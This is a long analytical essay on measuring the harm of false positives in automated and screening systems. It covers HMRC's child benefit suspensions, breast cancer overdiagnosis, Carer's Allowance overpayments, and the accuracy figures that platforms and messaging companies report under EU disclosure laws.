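The UK's child benefit checks show how much harm a false positive can do even when the person eventually gets her money back. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families on the basis of travel records. It says that staff made each decision. Its chief executive wrote to MPs that by 27 July 2026 about 14,400 of the families had turned out to be eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open (Marks, 2026).

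HMRC had therefore wrongly suspended payments to about 61% of the families. One mother lost her payments after a five-day trip to New York with her son, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. Another family never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

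Errors were more common in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible. A family that flies out of Belfast each summer and returns through Dublin would leave the same gap in the travel records every year. HMRC now excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland, and Marks says HMRC plans steps to avoid investigating people again for the same risk.

The reported number of families harmed depends on who counts as wrongly flagged. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* says that "over 8000" eligible claimants had their payments suspended. This figure leaves out another 5,327 claimants whose payments were also suspended and whom HMRC later cleared through employment records.

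Interim figures were even less reliable. In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 families, or 71%, and had found 1,109 non-compliant, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. HMRC's later corrected data show 12,800 eligible families, 1,000 ineligible and 10,000 open cases in December. Only 8% of closed cases were ineligible in December, but the share rose to 41% by February because HMRC confirmed eligible families much faster than ineligible ones. Given the cases still open in December, the final share could have been anywhere from 4% to 46%. A deployer that publishes an early predictive value should also publish the number of open cases beside it.

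### How long the payments stopped

HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore payments, but its weekly records allow a rough estimate. It had opened half of the enquiries by about 10 October. It had confirmed fewer than a fifth of the eligible families by the end of that month and 76% by mid-November. A typical suspension therefore probably lasted three to five weeks.

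About 7% of the eligible cases, or roughly 1,000 families, were still open at the end of December. Since HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, these families had probably gone without payments for at least two months. At 2026–27 rates, two months of payments comes to about £390 for a family with two children.

HMRC paid the missing benefit later, but backdating does not cover overdraft charges or the time families spent proving they lived in the UK. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent parents a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It also asked for evidence, including payslips and letters from a doctor and the child's school. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in seven months.

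The number of people who claim compensation, like the number who appeal, is a poor guide to how many had reason to. By April 2026 HMRC had paid compensation to 51 people, fewer than 0.4% of those wrongly suspended. The payments totalled £3,200, about £63 each. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as evidence about claimants' experience, but people had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything.

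HMRC had expected the checks to be only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, and less trouble than asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility periodically. It was probably right about total time. If reconfirming took ten minutes (an invented figure), the 6.9 million families who receive child benefit would spend 1.15 million hours on it. The roughly 9,000 eligible families whom employment records did not clear would each have had to spend about 130 hours on the checks to match that. But HMRC could ask families to reconfirm without suspending their payments, and its comparison left out the harm that suspensions cause.

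When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed about 650 new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible, so more than half of the closed cases were still false positives. These errors do much less damage because an eligible family that replies in time keeps receiving its money. Predictive value alone would not show most of this improvement.

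### Reporting the burden

Four additional figures would show what false positives cost people.

| Measure | How to calculate it | First child benefit rollout |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly flagged per year | Count each person once, and state how many the system flagged more than once | About 14,400, in three months |
| Wrongful flags per correct one | Wrong flags / correct flags | 1.5 |
| Median days to correction | Days from the first effect on the person until it ends | Not recorded; probably three to five weeks |
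| Losses not repaid | Wrongly flagged people's losses, minus refunds and compensation | Unknown |

The second measure contains the same information as predictive value, but it makes it easier to judge whether a programme is worthwhile because it gives the number of innocent people affected for each true case. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, 1,411 families lost payments wrongly and 2,245 lost them correctly, or 0.6 wrongful suspensions for each correct one. In the rollout, the ratio rose to 1.5.

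Deployers should measure the time to correct a false positive up to when the money arrives, not when an official closes the file. The median is more practical than the mean because a deployer can calculate it once half of the wrongly flagged people have had their cases corrected, rather than after the last correction. But the median can hide a group like the 1,000 families who waited two months, so the deployer should also publish how long the slowest tenth of corrections took.

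Losses that are never repaid are the hardest to measure. A deployer could ask a random sample of wrongly flagged people how much money and time they lost because of the error, then use the answers to estimate the total. HMRC estimated a return of £14 for every £1 it spent on the checks, but that counts only the government's own costs. Including the losses of eligible families would lower the return by an unknown amount.

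These figures should also separate minor consequences from serious ones, as Elmore did by estimating biopsies as well as false alarms. Someone who answers one letter and someone who loses two months of benefit both count as false positives, and a combined figure would hide how many people lost benefits.

### What the public will accept

These measures do not show how many false positives are too many. Wernick and colleagues tried to find out by surveying 1,550 Finnish adults in April 2023 about automated screening of air and sea passengers. Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers in which the software had flagged between one and 30 innocent people and up to four real criminals, then chose whether to prioritize identifying threats or protecting innocent passengers' privacy.

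The researchers converted each answer into a range. For someone who saw ten false alarms, they assumed a limit above ten if she chose security and below ten if she chose privacy. From these ranges they estimated an average limit of 25.8 false alarms per 200 passengers (12.9%) for air travel and 22.1 (11.1%) for sea travel.

The paper's introduction instead gives 14.7% for air and 9.7% for sea. According to its results, 14.7% is the estimate for women judging air travel and 9.7% is the estimate for men judging sea travel, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between air and sea travel.

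The survey is evidence that many Finns will tolerate false alarms for the sake of security, and that they tolerate somewhat more in air travel than at sea. A limit that people accept in one setting may therefore not apply in another. The 12.9% figure is not a rate the public has approved, because respondents chose between two general priorities and never named a number. The number of real criminals in the example had no detectable effect on their answers, though it probably would have if they had been weighing false alarms against successful detections.

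Finns also have unusually high trust in the police, and only 2.1% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Wernick and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept privacy violations because they expect these to happen to someone else. The example assumed that officers always recognise an innocent passenger when they check a flag. The harm it described was a loss of privacy, so it cannot justify the same error rate for a system that stops a family's income.

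Respondents also judged a single screening. If errors were independent, a passenger who took ten flights would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm at a false positive rate of 12.9%.

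## Overdiagnosis and findings that are correct but do no good

A correct flag can still harm the person it concerns. In breast screening this happens through overdiagnosis, when a mammogram finds a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS Breast Screening Programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* distinguishes this from a false positive, where the abnormality turns out not to be cancer. After a pathologist confirms the cancer, an overdiagnosed woman may have surgery, radiotherapy or hormone treatment that she did not need.

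Every standard metric counts a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer as a success. If 15% of the 510 cancers in the earlier table of 100,000 American screens were overdiagnosed, about 77 women gained nothing from having their cancer found, and only 3.7% of recalls, rather than 4.4%, found a cancer that would have caused illness. A new scanner that found the same cancers plus some harmless ones would have a higher detection rate, sensitivity and predictive value than the old one.

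### Estimating what nobody can observe

Doctors cannot tell which cancers are harmless, so they offer treatment for all of them. A woman who recovers may believe that screening saved her life, but neither she nor her surgeon can find out what the tumour would have done without treatment. Researchers therefore have to compare groups of women.

If screening only found cancers earlier, screened women would have more diagnoses at first and fewer later, and their total would eventually match that of unscreened women. Any excess that remains long after screening stops is overdiagnosis. *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) compared 57,493 English women who had breast cancer with 105,653 matched controls. In the year after a screen, the odds of a diagnosis were 2.3 times those of unscreened women. In the following year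 they were 60% lower, and after about seven years they were back to the unscreened level.

A study that stops too soon will count early diagnoses as overdiagnoses. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2026) modelled this for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. The share of DCIS cases that appeared to be overdiagnosed fell from 27% with two years of follow-up to 20% with 25 years.

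Randomised trials provide the fairest comparison, as long as the control group is not screened when the trial ends. Otherwise the controls will have overdiagnosed cancers too, and the excess in the screened group will shrink. Trends in incidence cover far more women. *Breast cancer incidence, by stage at diagnosis, and mortality* found that diagnoses rose substantially in 21 European countries between 1978 and 2019, largely because of more in situ and stage I cancers, while the most advanced cancers became less common. If the rise in early cancers exceeds the fall in late ones, overdiagnosis could explain the difference, but so could a real increase in the disease.

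Researchers can also estimate overdiagnosis by modelling how tumours grow. Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, used the records of 35,986 women, 718 of whom had breast cancer. They estimated from the pattern of cancers found at and between screenings that a growing tumour is detectable for an average of 6.6 years before it causes symptoms. They then used life tables to calculate how often a woman would die of something else during that time.

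### From 2% to 57%

In 2012 an independent panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reviewed the breast screening trials for the UK. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports the panel's estimate that 19% of cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening were overdiagnosed, or 129 for every 10,000 women. Blyuss and colleagues cite the same review for a figure of 11%. The figures differ because the panel divided the excess cancers by two totals. The 19% is a share of cancers diagnosed during the screening years, and the 11% is a share of those diagnosed over the whole follow-up.

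Ryser and colleagues estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening women every two years from 50 to 74 are overdiagnosed, with a wide uncertainty interval of 9.4% to 26.5%. Tumours that would never have progressed account for 6.1 percentage points, and the other 9.3 are cancers in women who would first have died of another cause. The overdiagnosed share rises from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last, because older women are more likely to die of something else.

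The newest British estimate is much lower. Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme*, found 2% to 4% more cancers in screened women than they would have expected without screening. They followed 2.5 million women for up to 33 years. The programme reached different areas of England and Wales at different times between 1988 and 1994, so they could compare women who had been invited with women who had not.

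| Source | Method | Overdiagnosed cancers as a share of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK panel, 2012 | Trials | Cancers in invited women during the screening years | 19% |
| UK panel, 2012 | Trials | Cancers in invited women over the whole follow-up | 11% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Model | Cancers found by screening | 15.4% |
| Blyuss and colleagues | Case–control study | Cancers found by screening | 3.7% |
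| Dibden and colleagues | Cohort study | Cancers expected without screening | 2–4% |

Different denominators explain only part of the spread. Dibden and colleagues think their estimate is below the panel's mainly because they followed women for longer. They acknowledge that today's programme may overdiagnose slightly more because it uses more sensitive equipment and screens women up to 70.

The low estimates depend heavily on statistical corrections. Women who accept a screening invitation may have a different risk of cancer from women who ignore it. Blyuss and colleagues assumed that attenders have a higher underlying risk, which reduced their estimate from 9.5% to 3.7%. They also seem to have transposed two digits when subtracting, and with the total in their own table the 3.7% would be 3.2%. Dibden and colleagues corrected in the opposite direction. Before that correction, they had found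 1% fewer cancers in screened women, and so no overdiagnosis. Their model also implies that being invited reduced the number of cancers by 6%. Screening cannot plausibly do that, so the error in the adjustments for age and period may be larger than the overdiagnosis being measured.

Model estimates vary even more. *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, a German analysis, puts the overdiagnosed share at 49% to 57%, mostly DCIS, and says that no valid empirical data exist to check it. Ryser and colleagues consider anything above 30% very unlikely, but they base this on their own model. The evidence is enough to conclude that overdiagnosis happens and probably accounts for well below half of the cancers found by screening, but not to give a single percentage.

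### What the NHS told women

Leaflets inviting British women to screening have mentioned overdiagnosis only since late 2013, according to Cancer Research UK's *Some women still don't understand overdiagnosis risk in breast screening* (2014). The new leaflet used the 2012 panel's numbers and based its presentation of them on a citizens' jury of 25 women. In the December 2023 edition, the NHS (2023) still told women that screening saves one life for every 200 women screened, while three of the 200 are treated for a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. That meant about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 women treated unnecessarily each year. The NHS acknowledged in the leaflet that experts disagreed about the numbers.

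A member of the panel that drew up the NHS breast cancer screening leaflets called them a "revolution" in giving patients balanced information, but regretted that the final version left out a diagram of what happens to 200 women with and without screening (Understanding Uncertainty, *A visualisation of the information in NHS Breast Cancer Screening leaflet*). The citizens' jury had liked a similar diagram, but a focus group had found it hard to understand.

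In April 2025 NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening* replaced the leaflet "Helping you decide", after a review with clinical, patient and charity groups. The NHS still names overdiagnosis as the main risk of screening, but no longer says how common it is or how many lives screening saves. It kept the figures for recall (four women in 100 need more tests) and predictive value (one of those four has cancer).

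There is a case for dropping the leaflet's old numbers, which implied three overdiagnosed women for every life saved. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimated 1.25, and the results of Dibden and colleagues imply roughly the reverse of the old ratio, with about three to five lives saved for each overdiagnosed woman. A woman who declined screening because of the old ratio might have been misled.

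Without a number, a woman invited for screening can't tell whether the main risk affects one woman in 70, roughly the panel's estimate, or one in 400, roughly that of Blyuss and colleagues. Fear of putting women off is a weak reason for leaving the number out. In a survey that Cancer Research UK describes, 7% of women said the information made them less likely to attend and 4% said more likely. The NHS could have given a range and explained why experts disagree.

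### Carer's Allowance

Benefit agencies also make findings that are correct but do little good. In the UK, people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week can claim Carer's Allowance. In November 2025 it paid £83.30 a week to carers earning less than £196 a week. Anyone who went over the limit by a penny had to repay the whole week's allowance, according to the BBC's *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report*. A carer who earned £1 too much every week for a year would earn £52 over the limit in total and owe the Department for Work and Pensions £4,331.60.

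HMRC sends DWP alerts about carers' earnings. For a carer with a steady wage, a payslip shows whether the alert is right, so the alerts' predictive value could be close to 100%. By February 2025 DWP was trying to recover money from nearly 87,000 carers, although the National Audit Office had found proven fraud in only a small number of cases, according to Which?'s *Unpaid carers' benefit debts could be written off*.

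Centre for Care's *Carer's Allowance overpayments inquiry* (2025) reports that an independent review led by the disability policy expert Liz Sayce blamed the overpayments on "systemic issues" rather than widespread mistakes by carers. One issue was DWP's guidance, which had been unclear for ten years. DWP had also built up a backlog of HMRC alerts, which it has promised to clear, according to Contact's *Government to reassess Carer's Allowance overpayments*. Delay makes the debt larger. If DWP stops the allowance four weeks after a carer's earnings pass the limit, she owes about £333, but if it takes a year she owes thirteen times as much for the same mistake.

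Some of the findings were wrong. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2026), the government said some cases may have relied on faulty guidance about averaging fluctuating earnings. DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) says the department is reassessing overpayments from April 2015 to September 2025. DWP expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, according to Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2026). A debt that came from bad guidance was a false positive, even if DWP had recorded it as a correct finding for years.

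Other carers did earn more than the limit, and they are the closest equivalent to overdiagnosed women. The finding against them is correct even if they didn't know they were over the limit, the excess was a few pounds, and DWP had the information all along.

### Net-widening

Software can produce many more such findings because it makes small breaches easy to detect. Criminologists call a similar effect net-widening. In *The Punitive City*, Cohen (1979) argued that alternatives to prison could bring more people under official control instead of replacing harsher punishments. American drug courts, for example, offer treatment instead of prison. According to Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Courts Can Lead to 'Net-Widening' and Increased Arrests*, their extra capacity led police and prosecutors to pursue $10 and $20 drug sales that they would previously have ignored.

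DWP now plans to respond to every earnings alert and is developing automation that links directly to HMRC data, according to its *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*. Faster checks should keep debts small. But if the earnings limit stays as it is, DWP will also catch carers for small breaches it would once have missed. The department says it is looking for ways to soften the limit.

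The standard metrics reward net-widening. Suppose the 4,000 correct flags in the benefit-claims example break down like this:

| Overpayment | Correct flags | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Under £50 | 2,400 | £60,000 |
| £50 to £1,000 | 1,200 | £480,000 |
| Over £1,000 | 400 | £2,000,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | £2,540,000 |

The smallest overpayments make up 60% of the correct flags but only 2.4% of the money. If the agency stopped flagging these 2,400 claims and changed nothing else, its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 32% and its predictive value from 20% to 9%, so an agency that wanted good figures would keep pursuing such claims.

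### Is a trivial breach like a harmless tumour?

A tumour is harmless if it would never have caused illness. This is a fact about the future that does not depend on anyone's opinion of screening, although nobody can observe it in a particular woman. By contrast, a carer who earns £1 over the limit has already broken the rule. Calling the finding against her excessive partly means judging the rule too strict or the penalty too high, and Parliament may disagree with that judgement.

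Agencies have reasons to enforce a rule even when breaches are small. An agency that ignored any overpayment below £50 would in effect raise the limit without asking Parliament, and claimants would soon learn about it. Small overpayments also cost the public money even if nobody detects them, whereas a harmless tumour does no harm until a doctor finds it. A finding may also discourage later breaches. Even the Notting Hill Carnival stops that found no breach might have encouraged the offenders to keep complying, but nobody can tell from a single case whether they did, because that again depends on future behaviour.

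A deployer should not have to publish a count of "excessive" findings, because the total would depend on the politics of whoever did the counting. But it can publish facts that people need to argue about the rule, such as the size of overpayments. In one respect this is easier than estimating overdiagnosis, because an official can see that an overpayment is £12, while a pathologist has no way to see that a tumour is harmless.

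### Severity and agency error

For findings that involve money, the deployer should publish a table of upheld findings by size, like the one above. An average would mislead, because the average overpayment in the example is £635 but most of the people flagged owe less than £50. Where the penalty is out of proportion to the breach, the deployer also needs to show the size of each. For Carer's Allowance, that means how far earnings exceeded the limit and how much DWP demanded back. For findings that don't involve money, such as those that get an account banned, the deployer could report how many concerned each rule and how many led to a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban.

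The deployer should also report what share of upheld findings resulted from its own mistakes. A finding counts if the agency gave the person wrong or unclear guidance, entered her details incorrectly, or failed to act on information it already had. Often the agency is only partly to blame, for instance when a carer reports a pay rise late and DWP then ignores an alert for six months. The agency can then split the overpayment by date, counting only the part that built up after the alert as its own error.

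An agency has a motive to classify its own mistakes as the claimant's. If DWP's staff had sorted Carer's Allowance cases by cause in 2020, they would presumably have relied on the same unclear guidance. The independent reviewers who audit a random sample of flags could also record the cause of each finding they uphold. This would add little work, since they would already be reading the file.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the system

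A severity table shows what the system found, but not what would have happened without it. Some claimants would have reported their new earnings a month later, and ordinary checks would have caught others. Counting these flags overstates what the system achieved, even though they are correct, just as counting cancers found only a little earlier overstates the benefit of screening.

The MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography shows how to measure the difference, because its main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared after a clear result. Finding more harmless tumours does not improve that number. Gommers and colleagues also reported how serious these later cancers were. In the AI group, 75 were invasive and 38 were larger tumours, against 89 and 48 in the other group. These differences favour AI but, like the overall one, could be due to chance. Both groups were screened, so the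 trial tested the benefit of adding AI rather than of mammography itself.

A benefits agency could do the same by randomly assigning half of its million claims to the system and half to its ordinary checks. A year later, it would audit random samples from both halves and estimate how much money it had wrongly paid out in each. Suppose the system's flags uncovered £1.27 million of overpayments in its half, but estimated losses were £2.4 million with the system and £2.8 million without it. The system would have saved £400,000, less than a third of what it found. The agency could then compare that saving with the cost of running the system and the harm to people wrongly flagged.

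Such an audit would need large samples, because wrongful claims are rare, and some agencies will object to leaving half their claims unscreened. An agency with a backlog already leaves some alerts unanswered, so it could choose at random which ones to answer first. An agency could instead introduce the system region by region in random order and compare regions that have it with those still waiting. Dibden and colleagues could study breast screening decades later only because the NHS had introduced it gradually and kept individual records. The rollout order was not random, which is one reason they needed so many corrections.

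## What current law makes deployers disclose

None of the main disclosure laws in the EU and the United States requires a deployer to compare outcomes with and without its system, and most do not require it to publish how many of its flags were wrong. Two of the five laws in the table yield a predictive value, and both apply to companies that moderate posts or scan messages. None of the five requires a government department that stops someone's benefits to publish one.

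| Law | Who reports | Required figure | Divided by | Who sees it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Accuracy, by a metric the provider chooses | Not specified | Deployers, and in most fields the public | Neither a predictive value nor a false positive count, unless the provider chooses one |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation | For precision, items flagged | The public | Predictive value |
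| EU message-scanning law | Email and messaging companies that choose to scan | Number and ratio of false positives | Items flagged, in a 2024 form | The public, regulators and the European Commission | Both, if companies follow the form |
| US prior authorization rule | Health insurers | Shares of requests approved, denied and approved after appeal | Requests, but unclear for appeals | The public | Neither |
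| New York City's hiring law | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race | Applicants in each group | The public | Neither |

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A benefits agency that used AI to decide whether to revoke a payment would be the deployer of such a system. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions it gives the deployer. The provider must also record accuracy for particular groups in technical documentation, which regulators can request.

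The Act lets the provider choose the metric, and Wernick and colleagues call its conditions for accuracy vague. In the benefit-claims example, the provider could report 98.3% accuracy, even though a system that flagged nobody would be 99.5% accurate. The provider could instead report a predictive value, which would be more helpful, but it would be based on the people in the provider's test, not the agency's claimants.

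The deployer must follow the instructions for using the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and assign competent staff to oversee it. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. But deployers do not have to count their wrong decisions, so an agency could comply fully without learning its error rate.

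Members of the public will be able to see some accuracy figures, because providers must upload their instructions to an EU database. Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are an exception, as they register in a section closed to the public and leave the instructions out. Wernick and colleagues cite this exception among several provisions that keep police AI secret. For screening air passengers, the Passenger Name Record Directive calls for criteria that keep the number of innocent people wrongly identified "to a minimum", but the authorities can withhold their methods on security grounds. Finnish law makes the detailed functioning of the screening software secret.

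The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Until those dates, the Act does not oblige providers of these systems to state an accuracy figure.

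### What online platforms reported

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires social networks, marketplaces, hosting companies and other online intermediaries to disclose the accuracy and error rate of any automated content moderation. According to the European Commission, they have had to include these figures in a content moderation report published at least once a year since 17 February 2024.

The early reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own format. A common template has applied since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice a year. Their first reports on the template covered the second half of 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026. Reports for January to June 2026 were due by the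 end of August, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Smaller services start with calendar year 2026 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), so their first full reports will appear in 2027.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first round of reports from the eight largest social media platforms. The template asks for accuracy, precision (predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). Those three figures are enough to work out what share of the tested content broke the rules. Every error is either a missed violation or a wrong flag. For each violation in the test, a system misses 1 − sensitivity, and it makes (1 − predictive value) / predictive value wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore:

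prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − sensitivity) + sensitivity × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Predictive value | Sensitivity | Implied prevalence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
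| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |

If each platform calculated its three figures from one set of content, YouTube tested its software on material that was almost all acceptable, and TikTok on material that was almost all in violation. TikTok may have tested mainly posts that had already been marked as suspicious. Flagging every post in its test would have given a predictive value of 96%, so the 97.6% that TikTok reported is little evidence of how well its software works. Of every 1,000 posts in the test, about 36 were acceptable, and the software wrongly flagged about 22 of them (both numbers are approximate because of rounding). The acceptable posts in the test were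 probably unusual, so this result does not mean that TikTok removes most acceptable posts.

For the same reason, X's predictive value of 99.8% is not evidence that its software is better than Facebook's, which had a predictive value of 96%. At most about one in 100 items in Facebook's test was a violation, compared with three-quarters of the items in X's. If Facebook's software kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate on a set like X's, its predictive value would be above 99.9%.

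Snapchat reported a sensitivity of 95%, a predictive value of 94% and an accuracy of 84%, which cannot all describe the same decisions. A system with that sensitivity and predictive value makes about 11 errors for every 100 violations, so its accuracy would be at least 89%, whatever share of the test items were violations. Snapchat may have averaged figures across countries, which can produce this kind of inconsistency.

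YouTube reported the strangest figure, a sensitivity of 0.15%. In a million items with the prevalence YouTube's figures imply, about 10,800 would break the rules. The software would flag 19 items, 16 of them correctly, and its accuracy would be 98.9%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. YouTube also reported taking 29.95 million moderation actions against users' content on its own initiative in those six months. If this software had prompted all of them, YouTube would have hosted about 17 billion violating items. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated sensitivity differently from other platforms. Trujillo and colleagues conclude only that the contrast with YouTube's figure for ads raises questions about what the metrics mean.

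The DSA also requires the largest platforms to break these figures down by the EU's 24 official languages, since software that works well in English may fail in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. In Belgium, for example, a national average could conceal poor results in Dutch, French or German.

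### From a predictive value to a count

A reader needs both the number of automated flags and their predictive value to estimate how many posts a platform wrongly flagged. Under the DSA, platforms must publish the number of moderation actions in periodic reports and submit a record of each decision to a public database. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025.

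The two sources often give different counts. TikTok reported 258.69 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contains 169.18 million. If 2.4% of these actions were wrong, in line with TikTok's predictive value, there would be 6.2 million errors by the first count and 4.1 million by the second. The gap is proportionally far larger for YouTube, which reported 29.95 million such actions but has only 170,000 in its database entries for users' content. Facebook's two counts are within 7% of each other.

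It is also unclear how many of the decisions were made by software. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single database entry as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as not automated, although it typically acted on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues find X's labeling implausible. They suggest that the European Commission define terms such as "partially automated" more precisely and check files automatically before platforms publish them. Those checks would catch a missing language or an impossible set of metrics like Snapchat's, but they would not reveal that two platforms had tested their software on different kinds of content. The template would therefore also have to specify how to draw the sample.

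### Error ratios for message scanning

Some email and messaging companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse images and the grooming of children. EU privacy law would prohibit this, but in 2021 the EU passed a temporary law that allowed it under some conditions. One condition required companies to publish the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of each scanning technology and send them to their data-protection regulator and the European Commission.

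The law lapsed on 3 April 2026. Its replacement received final approval on 23 July and runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The replacement excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The text Parliament adopted, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the earlier law's wording on errors. Companies must report within six months after the new law enters into force and then every January, so the first new reports are due in late January 2027 at the earliest.

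Five companies reported under the old law for 2023 and 2024. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists their error ratios and how each company calculated them.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that human reviewers did not confirm / all flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action / all flagged cases |
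| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored and account actions reversed / items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed / appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | Said it had too little data |

Meta appears to make fewer errors than Google, but it counted only the mistakes that users successfully appealed. In 2023 it acted on 3.6 million items, users appealed about 254,500 of those actions, and Meta reversed about 11,600. Meta divided reversals by actions, which gave an error ratio of 0.32%. Dividing by appeals, as LinkedIn did, would have given 4.6%. On the appeals evidence alone, the true share of wrong actions could be anywhere from 0.32% to 93%. It is probably near the bottom of that range if most of the items matched known abuse images, but Meta could have estimated it by reviewing a random sample of its actions.

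LinkedIn's 0% is zero reversals divided by zero appeals, which is not a number. It found two abuse images in 2023 and one in 2024, so there was little to measure. (The European Commission also lists one LinkedIn complaint for 2024, which is inconsistent with having no appeals.)

Google and the social app Yubo used the same method, and theirs are the only ratios from which a predictive value can be calculated. The predictive value was 99.5% for Google in 2024 and 87% for Yubo. Google's figure covers hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of images people have already confirmed as abuse. Yubo was looking for new abuse images and grooming, which requires software to judge material nobody has seen before. Its lower figure therefore doesn't show that its software is worse than Google's.

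Yubo calls its 87% "accuracy". The European Commission repeats the term and then cites research in which grooming detectors reached an "accuracy" of 92%, meaning the share of all conversations they classified correctly. The two figures measure different things, but a reader who compared them would conclude that Yubo's software was five percentage points worse than the research systems.

The European Commission makes a similar mistake. It says a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". This confuses the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1%, with the false positive rate. Suppose the classifier scans a million images, 100 of them illegal, and catches 80. It would wrongly flag about one image at 99% precision, but about 1,000 at a 0.1% false positive rate, in which case only about 7% of its flags would be right.

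Even a very low error rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The European Commission cites tests in which PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, had a false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion. Microsoft processed about 21 billion items worldwide in 2023 and 2024, so if that rate applied per item, it would expect less than one error. Yet it reversed its initial decisions on 34 items. PhotoDNA may still have matched every image correctly, because a decision based on a correct match is also wrong if the image in the database was never illegal.

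### A form that nobody used

The form in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) defines the error rate as the number of automatic flags that human reviewers find to be wrong, divided by the total number of automatic flags. Companies must calculate it separately for known images, new images and grooming. They must also report the counts behind it, including how many flags people reviewed.

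None of the five companies used the form for 2024. They argued that it became available only towards the end of the reporting period, since the European Commission adopted it that November. They also combined all their technologies into one figure, which the law itself did not allow.

The definition works only if people review every flag. Suppose software flags 10,000 images and staff review 1,000 of them, finding 100 wrong. The form's error rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%, although 10% of the reviewed flags were wrong. A company could therefore lower its published error rate by reviewing fewer flags. Readers can correct for this using the number reviewed, which the form also includes, but only if the company chose those flags at random. The new law again provides for a common format, so the European Commission could change the calculation to divide by flags reviewed.

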